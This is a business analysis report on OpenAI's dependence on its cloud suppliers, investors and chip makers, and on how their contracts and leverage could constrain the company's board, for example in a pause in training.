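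OpenAI has used a change-of-control clause as a supplier. After SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, OpenAI decided to cancel Cursor's contract for OpenAI's models, as it explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. OpenAI's managers therefore know what such a clause can do, and presumably try to keep it out of the contracts they depend on.

The missing text could still contain unexpected terms. CoreWeave redacted several sentences in the sections on termination and transfer, and the unpublished order forms override the master agreement wherever the two conflict.

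### Most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are secret

Much less is known about OpenAI's larger contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a November tally by a site that covers AI stocks, counts signed OpenAI contracts worth up to $730.4 billion. No public document shows whether OpenAI can cancel the contracts that make up $688 billion (94%) of that total.

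The gap exists because OpenAI is a private company and doesn't have to file its contracts, so the tally relies on its suppliers' filings and on announcements. About $550 billion of the total is with Oracle and Microsoft, which can report large orders without publishing the contracts. CoreWeave, a much smaller company, filed the May agreement as an exhibit.

The remaining $42.4 billion is with CoreWeave and Cerebras, a chip company that agreed in January 2026 to provide OpenAI with 750 megawatts of capacity. AIStockWire classes both as partly cancellable. The visible text of CoreWeave's published agreement allows termination only if something goes wrong, so it supports that label only in a narrow sense. If CoreWeave's share is still $22.4 billion, Cerebras's is about $20 billion, roughly twice the "more than $10 billion" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing*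 (2026). The companies have therefore probably enlarged the deal or set a higher ceiling.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, has had to disclose more because it filed to sell shares to the public. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, including minimum-spending deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But Anthropic can end those three deals if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach.

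OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft probably have a similar exit, since it is a standard term. A right to cancel at will is much less likely, because Oracle's lenders would hardly have accepted a customer that could cancel without paying. But OpenAI may have rights to reduce or postpone part of an order, which would greatly change the cost of a long pause in training. The directors can ask management for these terms, but outsiders will probably have to wait until OpenAI files for its own stock market listing.

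### TensorWave: the same dependence at a smaller firm

OpenAI is now placing large orders with companies much smaller than CoreWeave. On 16 November 2026 TensorWave, a cloud company in Las Vegas, announced that it would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years, a little over a third of the capacity planned for Oracle's campus in Abilene. TensorWave uses only chips made by AMD, Nvidia's main rival, and the order is part of an existing partnership between AMD and OpenAI. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports that the first machines should be running in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. OpenAI will not share the machines with other customers.

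The companies did not disclose the price. Judging roughly from other deals, the contract would be worth about $6 billion at the price per megawatt first reported for Cerebras and about $30 billion at Oracle's. TensorWave raised $350 million from investors in June, so it will need far more than that to buy the chips, and it has not said where the money will come from. Loans against the OpenAI contract are the obvious possibility, since CoreWeave has shown that banks will make them, although AMD or another investor might pay for part of the equipment.

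Like Oracle, TensorWave would be in a poor position to threaten OpenAI, since this is its largest project so far. The greater danger for OpenAI is that TensorWave fails to raise the money or builds too slowly. OpenAI could survive that, because the capacity is small compared with what it has ordered elsewhere.

Small suppliers would be more of a problem if OpenAI had to cut its spending everywhere at once. In 2023 it would have needed easier terms only from Microsoft, which could have covered them from its own profits. Now it would have to negotiate with each supplier separately, and a small supplier that had borrowed against its contract might need its lenders' permission to agree.

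## Amazon: supplier, investor and distributor at once

Amazon rents compute to OpenAI, owns about 5% of the company and sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Microsoft is also a supplier, investor and distributor, but it had a contract that kept OpenAI's API on Azure. When OpenAI gave Amazon products to sell in February 2026, Microsoft considered suing both companies. The dispute ended two months later, when Microsoft gave up the exclusive rights it had kept through OpenAI's restructuring.

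### A large contract with a rich supplier

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, signed a $38 billion contract with OpenAI in November 2025, soon after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal. Amazon and OpenAI had signed a confidentiality agreement in May 2023, and GeekWire suggests that Microsoft's restrictions were one reason a deal took so long. OpenAI announced on 27 February 2026 that the companies were adding $100 billion to the contract over eight years (OpenAI, 2026). The $138 billion total is about 19% of the value of the signed OpenAI contracts in AIStockWire's November tally.

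As part of the expansion, OpenAI agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of capacity built on Trainium, an AI chip that Amazon designs. Oracle's agreement covers more than twice that capacity. Amazon (2026) expected the Trainium capacity to start ramping up only in 2027, so at the end of 2026 Amazon had much less compute to withhold than the value of its contract suggests.

That will change as OpenAI moves work onto Trainium. Only Amazon offers the chip, and OpenAI has to adapt its software to it, so leaving Amazon will become more expensive each year. OpenAI has some protection if the chips underperform. Amazon disclosed in its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) that the deal includes "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips", but gave no details.

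Amazon could survive the loss of OpenAI much more easily than Oracle could. The expansion is worth an average of $12.5 billion a year, while Amazon's sales were $181.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. AWS had about $364 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of March, of which OpenAI accounted for at most 38%, compared with more than half at Oracle. Even so, Amazon's building programme uses about as much cash as its operations generate. In the year to March 2026, its operations generated $148.5 billion, and it spent $151 billion on property and equipment.

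Amazon also has another customer for its Trainium chips in Anthropic, which already trains its Claude models on them. Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings at about $74 billion at the end of March, more than the $50 billion it has since finished paying for its OpenAI shares. If OpenAI gave up its Trainium capacity, Anthropic could probably use much of it. Oracle has no such fallback for its OpenAI sites, so a threat from Amazon to walk away would be easier to believe than one from Oracle. Amazon would still risk a lawsuit for breach of contract and a fall in the value of its OpenAI shares.

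### The conditions on $35 billion

Amazon agreed in February to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a $110 billion funding round that also included SoftBank and Nvidia. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter. The other $35 billion came under a separate agreement, and Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes its main terms:

- Amazon could buy any or all of the remaining shares whenever it wanted.
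- It had to buy them if OpenAI reached "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, subject to further conditions.
- If Amazon had not invested the full amount by 31 December 2028, the commitment would end.

GeekWire found more terms in the investment agreement, which Amazon filed with parts blacked out. Amazon would have had five business days to pay after a milestone, or at least four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a planned listing. Either company could ask a court to make the other carry out the deal. Amazon's $35 billion commitment also depended on the agreement under which it would sell services based on OpenAI's models, and would end if that agreement did. The companies have not published the services agreement, so outsiders cannot tell what would have ended it.

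Amazon also redacted the milestone. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that the milestone was tied to AGI. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the report was wrong. But his answer does not rule out a deal in which reaching AGI triggers a payment.

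Amazon disclosed on 31 July 2026 that it had paid another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It did not explain why it had paid. OpenAI had not gone public, and the Financial Times reported that it had not reached the technical milestone either, according to a Chinese summary by 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. So Amazon used its right to buy early, giving up the chance to wait until the end of 2028 and perhaps never pay.

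### Money promised and money paid

An investor can use money as leverage only while it can still withhold payment. Amazon could do so between February and July 2026. It could not simply refuse to pay after a milestone or a listing, but before then it could choose when to pay, or whether to pay at all.

The investment terms gave OpenAI's directors financial reasons to favour certain decisions, so Amazon did not have to ask for them. A listing would have brought in $35 billion from Amazon alone, about eight months of OpenAI's revenue at the rate reported in October. If the secret milestone depended on a new model, holding that model back for safety could have postponed the payment. OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep its distribution deal with Amazon, even if Microsoft objected.

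Amazon could not take its money back once it had paid. It now holds about 5% of OpenAI, according to 张. That stake is far too small to remove a director of OpenAI Group, and Amazon's published summary of the terms does not mention a board seat. Amazon's OpenAI shares may carry votes, since Amazon calls its Anthropic stock "nonvoting" but does not use that word for its OpenAI stock.

Amazon cannot quickly sell its shares in protest either. According to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, the shares would become common stock if OpenAI listed, and Amazon expects to have to hold them for a customary period afterwards. Now that it has paid, Amazon has one less way to press OpenAI and a large interest in its success. Like any other investor, it can still refuse to join the next funding round.

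### What Amazon was allowed to sell

In the February deal, OpenAI also gave Amazon two products to distribute. One was Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps. AWS became its exclusive third-party distributor, so a customer could get Frontier from OpenAI or Amazon but not from any other cloud company. The other was a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which OpenAI and Amazon would develop together and offer through Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models. OpenAI expected to launch it within a few months.

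Microsoft's contract still required the API to run on Azure. On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that Azure remained the exclusive cloud provider for "stateless" OpenAI APIs. Whether Amazon could sell the new products therefore depended on the difference between stateless and stateful.

In a stateless call, the model keeps no record of the exchange. For example, a shop's software might send the model a customer's complaint and get back a draft reply. If the customer writes again, the software has to send the whole correspondence. VentureBeat explains that most developers had used OpenAI's models this way.

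In a stateful system, the shop hands the complaint to an agent. The system around the model stores the emails, records the shop's promise of a refund, and has permission to open the payment software. When the customer writes on Thursday, the agent continues where it stopped. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* describes the planned environment as managing memories, connections to tools, and permissions.

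In OpenAI and Amazon's view, the shop's draft reply had to come through Azure, but its agent could run on AWS. However, an agent still works by sending the model one request after another, and the surrounding system adds the stored history each time, just as the shop's own software would. An AWS product could therefore be a new kind of service to the customer and still make thousands of ordinary model calls. If Microsoft's contract covered those calls, storing the results at Amazon would not exempt them.

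Frontier was awkward for a different reason. GeekWire reported that it would still run on Azure even when Amazon sold it. Microsoft would earn money from the computing while Amazon, its biggest cloud rival, had the customer.

### The threat to sue, March 2026

On 18 March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon (summarised in Reuters, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). The dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS when its contract required customers to reach its models through Azure. Microsoft executives thought the companies' approach was not feasible and would violate the spirit of the contract, if not the letter. Their objection may well have concerned the underlying model calls, though Reuters does not give their technical argument.

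A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We will sue them if they ..." In a milder official statement, a Microsoft spokesperson repeated the sentence about stateless APIs and expressed confidence that OpenAI understood its "legal obligation". The companies were already trying to settle the matter before Frontier launched on AWS.

It is unclear who would have won. Microsoft's own executives apparently doubted that the wording of the contract supported them. Microsoft had also agreed in the February statement that collaborations like the Amazon deal "were always contemplated under our agreements", which OpenAI's lawyers would surely have quoted. But the same statement confirmed Azure's exclusivity, and the contract is not public.

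Even a lawsuit that Microsoft was not sure of winning could have delayed the new products. Large companies might have hesitated to build their systems on a service that a judge could order Amazon to withdraw, and Amazon also had reason to hesitate before investing another $35 billion in OpenAI.

### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract two months after the Amazon deal and six weeks after the threat became public. OpenAI (2026) lists the new terms:

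- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.
- Azure remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". Products appear there first, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need.
- Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, regardless of its technical progress, up to a total cap.
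- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

The dispute ended when OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud, because it no longer had to be decided whether an agent was stateful. Because Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive, OpenAI can also give other companies the same rights.

Azure's remaining privileges are vague. The announcement does not specify how much of OpenAI's work a primary cloud must receive, or how long a product must be on Azure before it appears elsewhere. Launching a product on Azure a few hours before AWS might meet the terms. Microsoft's most definite claim on future orders is still OpenAI's October 2025 promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

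Microsoft's revenue share is now more secure, but it is capped. Until April, an expert panel's finding that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have ended both the payments and Azure's exclusivity over the API. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* reports that the companies removed the AGI clause. Microsoft can now count on payments until 2030 or until they reach the cap, whichever comes first. Neither company has published the cap, so outsiders can't tell how much the added security is worth.

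The change lets OpenAI's directors discuss the scientific question of whether the company has built AGI without putting Microsoft's revenue at risk. It also reduces their bargaining power with Microsoft even further.

### Did Microsoft's rights still matter, or did Amazon's money defeat them?

Microsoft's contract still mattered. OpenAI and Amazon had signed their deal on the view that the contract didn't cover stateful products, but OpenAI renegotiated with Microsoft instead of testing that view in court. According to 张, people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after the April amendment.

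Amazon's accounts suggest that the first part of the $35 billion probably did arrive after the amendment. At the end of April, Amazon disclosed that it had put another $5 billion into Anthropic since March, but it mentioned no new payment to OpenAI. Microsoft's objections may have held up more money than Microsoft invested in OpenAI from 2019 to 2023.

Microsoft also got something for withdrawing them. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would no longer stop if OpenAI achieved AGI, and Microsoft could stop paying OpenAI. Microsoft would probably not have won those terms if its rights had been worthless, though it might have preferred a deal without the cap.

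On the other hand, Microsoft gave up the exclusivity it had threatened to enforce. Axios' *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (2026) had suggested in February that the deal could loosen Microsoft's power. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the day of the amendment. Without Amazon's offer, OpenAI would have had less reason to reopen a contract it had signed only six months earlier, and might have found it harder to persuade Microsoft that it would risk a lawsuit.

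OpenAI paid for its freedom with its own future revenue, not with Amazon's money. The published terms don't have Amazon paying Microsoft, and most of Amazon's investment came after the settlement. But Amazon's promise made the settlement worth the price to OpenAI.

Microsoft had reasons to settle. It owned about 27% of OpenAI, so a lawsuit that drove away $35 billion would have damaged its investment and made OpenAI's Azure order less secure. As of February, Microsoft was also entitled to a share of what OpenAI earned through other cloud companies, GeekWire reported. If that is still true, Microsoft profits when Amazon sells OpenAI's models. A lawsuit between Microsoft and OpenAI would also have been badly timed, because jury selection in Elon Musk's case against both companies began on the day they announced the amendment.

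The evidence suggests that Microsoft had a right it could sell but could not easily use to stop OpenAI. It could delay a deal with a rival and charge for its consent, as it had when OpenAI needed approval for the restructuring. Both times it gave up a power to obstruct in return for better financial terms, and it could not sell the same power again. After April 2026 Microsoft still supplied much of OpenAI's compute and owned a large stake in the company, but it had lost its main contractual grounds for objecting to OpenAI's other partners.

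Amazon had acquired a smaller exclusive right of its own. AWS is the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, and OpenAI's deal with Microsoft did not change that. If OpenAI wants to sell Frontier through Azure or Google, it may have to negotiate with Amazon first.

### Google Cloud, a competitor on both sides of the counter

OpenAI's models reached Google Cloud, the third big American cloud, on 21 October 2026. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, reported that Google's customers would be able to pay for the models and for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with money they had already committed to Google. This matters to large companies, which often promise to spend a minimum amount with a cloud provider and do not want to set up a separate account with OpenAI.

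The launch was more limited than the announcement. Google began with an invitation-only preview of three models, which customers could use only for development and internal testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). Fried reported that Google planned to open the service to everyone in the following weeks.

Google competes with OpenAI through its own Gemini models, but its cloud business earns money whichever model a customer chooses. Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried that customers would still pay Google for its platform, data services and security. He expected cloud companies to compete on how well they handled customers' data and costs once every cloud offered the best models.

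As a distributor, Google has little power over OpenAI. If it stopped selling the models, customers could still get them from Azure, AWS or OpenAI itself, although some would find it inconvenient to move their data. In 2023, Microsoft was the only cloud company that could sell them. Sales are therefore one part of OpenAI's business where adding partners has clearly made each one easier to replace.

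Google has supplied OpenAI with compute for much longer than it has sold OpenAI's models. In July 2025, two months after the companies completed their cloud deal, OpenAI added Google to its published list of suppliers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI lists Google as cloud partner amid growing demand for computing capacity* (2025). The companies have not disclosed how much capacity the deal covers. OpenAI's contracts with its other suppliers account for all of the $730.4 billion in AIStockWire's tally, so Google's contract is either small or missing from it.

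OpenAI may soon buy Google's chips as well. In late October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported, citing one person familiar with the plan, that OpenAI planned to buy tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips Google designs. The price and other terms were unknown. A few days later, LeMagIT's *L’idée discutable d’OpenAI d’acheter des puces à Google Cloud* (2026) reported that OpenAI had half-confirmed that it would install TPUs in data centres dedicated to its models. LeMagIT thought OpenAI wanted more computing time to sell and doubted that this would be profitable.

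Buying Google's chips would leave OpenAI less exposed than renting them. Google can switch off a chip in its own data centre, but not easily one in a building that OpenAI or Oracle controls. It could still refuse to sell more, or be slow with repairs and software updates.

Google has less reason than OpenAI's other large suppliers to want OpenAI to do well. Oracle needs OpenAI's payments, and Microsoft and Amazon own its stock. If OpenAI failed, Google would lose a customer but also be rid of a competitor to Gemini. Dependence on Google would therefore be riskier for OpenAI than dependence on any of the others, but nothing in the known deals suggests that OpenAI depends on Google.

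## Chip makers: the suppliers behind the suppliers

When OpenAI moves work from Microsoft's cloud to Oracle's, the work usually still runs on Nvidia chips. In November 2026 Nvidia was shipping its newest system, Vera Rubin, to Azure, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google Cloud and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a digest of a stock market filing. All of these except Nebius supply OpenAI, so a shortage at Nvidia could delay four of OpenAI's cloud suppliers at once.

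OpenAI has also ordered chips from AMD and Cerebras and designed one of its own with Broadcom. At the end of 2026, most of the computing capacity from these chips was still only planned.

### How much of OpenAI's capacity depends on Nvidia

Cloud companies sell computing and rarely publish which chips a customer gets, so any figure is an estimate. AIStockWire's tally of signed contracts gives a starting point:

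| Supplier | Value of signed contracts | Likely chips |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Mostly Nvidia |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Mostly Nvidia, some of Microsoft's own |
| Amazon | $138 billion | Nvidia for the first $38 billion, largely Amazon's Trainium for the rest |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | Nvidia |
| Cerebras | About $20 billion | Cerebras |

If Oracle, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Amazon's first contract use only Nvidia chips, about $610 billion of the total, or 84%, depends on Nvidia. But Oracle and Microsoft could install AMD's chips, or OpenAI's own, in some of their buildings. If a third of their capacity used those chips, Nvidia's share would fall to about 58%. A reasonable guess is between 60% and 85%. The share could be higher, because the tally leaves out a huge campus in Ohio that will use Nvidia chips almost exclusively.

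Nvidia's share is lower when measured in gigawatts. The plans for AMD, Broadcom, Trainium and Cerebras chips add up to 18.75 gigawatts, while Oracle's 2025 agreement and the Ohio campus add up to 12.5, which gives Nvidia 40%. This is probably too low, because Microsoft, CoreWeave and Google have not published how many gigawatts they will supply. This measure also gives a chip planned for 2029 the same weight as one in use today. Amazon's Trainium capacity and the first AMD capacity with a named provider both start in 2027, so Nvidia's share of the machines OpenAI was using at the end of 2026 was probably above 85%.

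### Nvidia: a smaller investment and a large guarantee

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion while OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would pay as each gigawatt came into use, so OpenAI would have had to keep installing Nvidia's chips to collect the money. The letter did not bind either company. More than two months later, Nvidia's finance chief acknowledged that they still had no final contract (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*).

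Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares in the February 2026 funding round, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Amazon paid $50 billion for about 5% of the company, so Nvidia probably owns about 3%. An ordinary share purchase does not depend on later chip orders, so in that respect the smaller deal left OpenAI freer than the $100 billion deal would have.

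Nvidia tied its money to its chips again in August 2026. SB Energy, SoftBank's subsidiary, is building the Ohio campus and will lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI has no strong credit rating to reassure the people financing the buildings, so Nvidia agreed to cover part of the rent and power bills if OpenAI defaults. Nvidia describes the terms in its quarterly report for the period to July:

- The guarantees cover leases for about 4.25 gigawatts and are capped at $105 billion.
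- They take effect in nine phases, the first in the fiscal year that begins in early 2028.
- In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions.
- Nvidia alone decides whether to support a further 3.8 gigawatts.
- The guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

This deal also shrank before the companies signed it. Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026) reports that in July they had discussed a guarantee of $250 billion and another $350 billion to finance the chips. The first 800 megawatts should open by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

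The Nvidia-only condition resembles Microsoft's old exclusivity, but it applies to one campus rather than the whole company. It could last a long time, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the announcement (Nvidia, 2026) that OpenAI would be able to upgrade the site with each new generation of chips. A good credit rating would end the guarantees, but it is unclear from Nvidia's summary whether it would also let OpenAI install other chips.

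OpenAI will want Nvidia's goodwill when it builds the second half of the campus, because Nvidia is free to refuse its support. Another company might provide the guarantee, but few could promise sums that large.

### AMD: shares in return for using its chips

Under an October 2025 agreement, OpenAI plans to install 6 gigawatts of AMD chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each (Nexithon Technologies, *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan*, 2026). OpenAI gains this right in stages, as it deploys the chips and as AMD's share price passes set levels.

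*AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) put the value of the full warrant at about $72.6 billion in late November 2026, which implies an AMD share price of about $454. The last shares vest only at $600, so OpenAI could not yet have collected the whole amount even if every chip had been running.

The warrant is in effect a discount that rewards OpenAI for building. Spread evenly over 6 gigawatts, it is worth about $12 billion per gigawatt. If the board stopped the company from adding capacity, it would delay that income as well as the costs. Managers telling the directors what a pause would cost could fairly include the delayed income.

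The companies planned to start installing the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. TensorWave, the only specialist AI cloud they have named so far, expects its first machines for OpenAI in the first half of 2027. It had 35 megawatts of capacity in November and has promised OpenAI 457. AMD's venture arm has invested in TensorWave, as Dina notes, so AMD has some reason to help if TensorWave runs short of money. Other providers may already be installing AMD chips for OpenAI without announcing it.

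AMD needs OpenAI less than it did in 2025. Meta holds a similar warrant, and Anthropic has ordered 2 gigawatts of GPUs, the first due in the first half of 2027, according to *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* (James, 2026). Anthropic's first chips are due at about the same time as TensorWave's. If production falls behind, AMD will have to choose which customer's order to delay.

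### Broadcom and Cerebras: chips that depend on OpenAI

Broadcom helps other companies turn their own chip designs into products. In October 2025, it agreed with OpenAI to deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed chips, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. The two companies unveiled the first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. It is for inference, which means running trained models, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference*.

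Financing for these chips has lagged behind their design. In October Broadcom was arranging more than $50 billion for the project, with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone among the possible lenders, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Cailianshe (2026), another Chinese outlet, described the talks as at an early stage. The plan to begin installing chips in 2026 therefore still lacked much of its money that October.

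If OpenAI stopped paying for Nvidia chips, their owner could rent them to almost any AI company, but a chip that OpenAI designed for its own models would have far fewer other users, perhaps none. Whoever finances Jalapeño will therefore depend on OpenAI's payments even more than CoreWeave's banks do, and will probably want strong protection in the contract. Yicai reports that Apollo was also discussing a loan to Oracle for chips, so the same lender could end up financing two of OpenAI's suppliers.

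OpenAI has some freedom to replace Broadcom. It disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung in September 2026, and Broadcom's shares fell. However, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*, questioned whether Samsung had taken any of Broadcom's work. A new partner could help with the next chip but could not quickly take over one about to go into production.

Cerebras makes unusually large chips for inference and runs them itself, so it is both a chip maker and a cloud company. OpenAI's 750-megawatt order runs through 2028 (Prior, 2026, *$1 Billion OpenAI Deal Puts Cerebras Systems*). OpenAI has also lent Cerebras about $1 billion and holds warrants on its shares. Cerebras is in no position to threaten OpenAI, which is its customer, its lender and a likely shareholder.

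Cerebras could still deliver late. *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reports that a shortage of data-centre space was already reducing the company's profit margins in June. Even if Cerebras delivers all 750 megawatts on time, that is less than a fifth of what Nvidia has agreed to guarantee in Ohio.

### Why a second chip is a weaker substitute than a second cloud

Suppose OpenAI wants to move a model from Nvidia chips at Azure to the same chips at CoreWeave. Engineers copy the files, connect them to CoreWeave's storage and network, and test the result. Most of the code that makes the chips calculate stays the same.

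Moving the model to AMD chips takes more work. Large models rely on thousands of small programs, called kernels, that carry out operations such as multiplying matrices. Engineers tune each kernel to a particular chip's memory and circuits. They usually write kernels for Nvidia chips with Nvidia's CUDA software, and AMD's equivalent is ROCm. A kernel that is fast on one chip may run slowly on the other or not at all, so engineers have to convert and retune it. They may also have to divide the model differently among the chips, because chip designs differ in how much memory they have and how they connect machines.

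Training on a new chip is also difficult because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, and over weeks of calculation these small differences can make a training run unstable. OpenAI would need to test a new chip at scale before using it to train its most expensive model. Mistakes in inference are easier to catch and reverse, which helps explain why OpenAI's first chip and its Cerebras contract are both for inference.

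OpenAI can prepare by keeping its software working on several chip designs. This takes engineering time even if OpenAI never switches, but without it a second chip is no help in an emergency. AI is reducing the work involved. AMD plans to use Anthropic's Claude to speed up the development of ROCm (Constantin, 2026, *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic*), and OpenAI's own models can presumably help it convert kernels. The difference in difficulty between changing clouds and changing chips is therefore likely to shrink, though OpenAI will still be limited by the supply of manufactured chips.

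The alternatives to Nvidia share some of its suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes advanced chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras, and most AI chips need the same scarce kind of fast memory. When Nvidia reserves factory capacity or memory, AMD and Broadcom cannot use it. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers, mainly for memory and manufacturing, rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion by late October.

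### What Nvidia could do to OpenAI

Nvidia's main leverage over OpenAI is its control over who gets new chips first. In its July report Nvidia acknowledged "certain supply constraints", so some customers have to wait. If Nvidia sent Oracle's next shipment to another customer, OpenAI would get its capacity later, and it would have trouble finding the same chips at CoreWeave or Azure if Nvidia delayed their orders too. Nvidia cannot switch off ChatGPT, because the cloud companies own the chips it runs on. Those chips would keep working if Nvidia and OpenAI fell out, although Nvidia could be slow with repairs and software updates.

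Nvidia would lose little by moving chips to other buyers. Fortune reported in August that AI labs will provide about a quarter of its business next year, and that its finance chief called its platform "fungible", able to serve other customers if a partner changes its plans. About half of its data-centre sales already go to buyers other than the biggest cloud companies (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*). Nvidia can also sell its hardware one rack at a time, which Oracle cannot do with its buildings.

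It could also raise prices. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the fiscal year that starts in early 2027. This is an ordinary commercial decision, not a sign of pressure on OpenAI. But higher chip prices would affect the price of every new cloud contract, whichever company OpenAI chose.

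Owning shares in OpenAI does little to restrain Nvidia. The $30 billion it invested is less than its average monthly revenue in the quarter to October. The Ohio guarantees will matter more once they take effect, because from 2028 a default by OpenAI could cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars.

American antitrust law generally lets a company choose its customers, but a dominant company may not use that freedom to shut out competitors. Nvidia would therefore invite a lawsuit and an investigation if it delayed OpenAI's chips because OpenAI had bought from AMD. The legal case would be much weaker if Nvidia delayed them because it disliked a decision by OpenAI's board, since no rival chip maker would have suffered. A court would also take far longer to decide than OpenAI could comfortably wait.

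Nvidia could sell OpenAI's chips to other buyers, but those buyers also give it a reason to treat OpenAI fairly. It supplies OpenAI largely through Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and other cloud companies, and it would have to break its promises to them to withhold OpenAI's chips. These companies are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and several design their own chips. If Nvidia delayed deliveries to punish one buyer, the others would have good reason to speed up that work. This risk is probably the most effective restraint on Nvidia, which also has no obvious motive to withhold OpenAI's chips. No public evidence shows that it has ever threatened to delay them.

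### How far Nvidia's position undoes the benefit of many clouds

OpenAI already depended on Nvidia in 2023, through the chips in Microsoft's data centres, and adding clouds has done little to reduce that dependence. The additional clouds still protect OpenAI if a single cloud company shuts it out, goes bankrupt or refuses to build.

They offer much less protection for growth. If Nvidia cannot or will not deliver, OpenAI gains little from a contract with another cloud company that is waiting for the same chips. This matters most for training new models, because the alternatives to Nvidia closest to use are mainly for inference. For new training capacity in 2027, dependence on Nvidia probably cancels most of the benefit of having many cloud suppliers. Nvidia is not a pivotal supplier in the narrow sense of being able to stop OpenAI's existing operations, but OpenAI could not carry out its expansion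 plans without it.

The board has less to fear from Nvidia than OpenAI's dependence on it might suggest. Like Oracle, Nvidia has no reason to object to a short delay to a model. It would care more about a long halt to new data centres. But as long as other customers are waiting, it could sell the chips to them, whereas Oracle would still have to pay rent. Nvidia will have more reason to object if chips stop being scarce, and from 2028, when it starts to guarantee OpenAI's rent in Ohio.

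## What theory predicts when one supplier becomes several

OpenAI used to buy its compute from one company and now buys it from at least six. Two lines of research suggest opposite effects on outside pressure. According to research on supply contracts and on power, a buyer has more freedom once it has alternatives. Research on debt suggests that a company has less freedom as more parties acquire claims on it, because more of them must agree before it can change its plans. Most of this research predates large AI companies, so it can indicate what to look for in OpenAI's contracts but cannot establish whether pressure on the board has risen or fallen.

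### Hold-up and the case for a second source

The economic case for having alternatives starts from investments that lose much of their value outside one relationship. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printing press. A publisher rents it for $5,500 a day, which just covers the owner's costs of $4,000 for the machine and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can demand a discount of almost $2,000 a day, a tactic economists call hold-up, and the owner will do better to accept than to switch customers.

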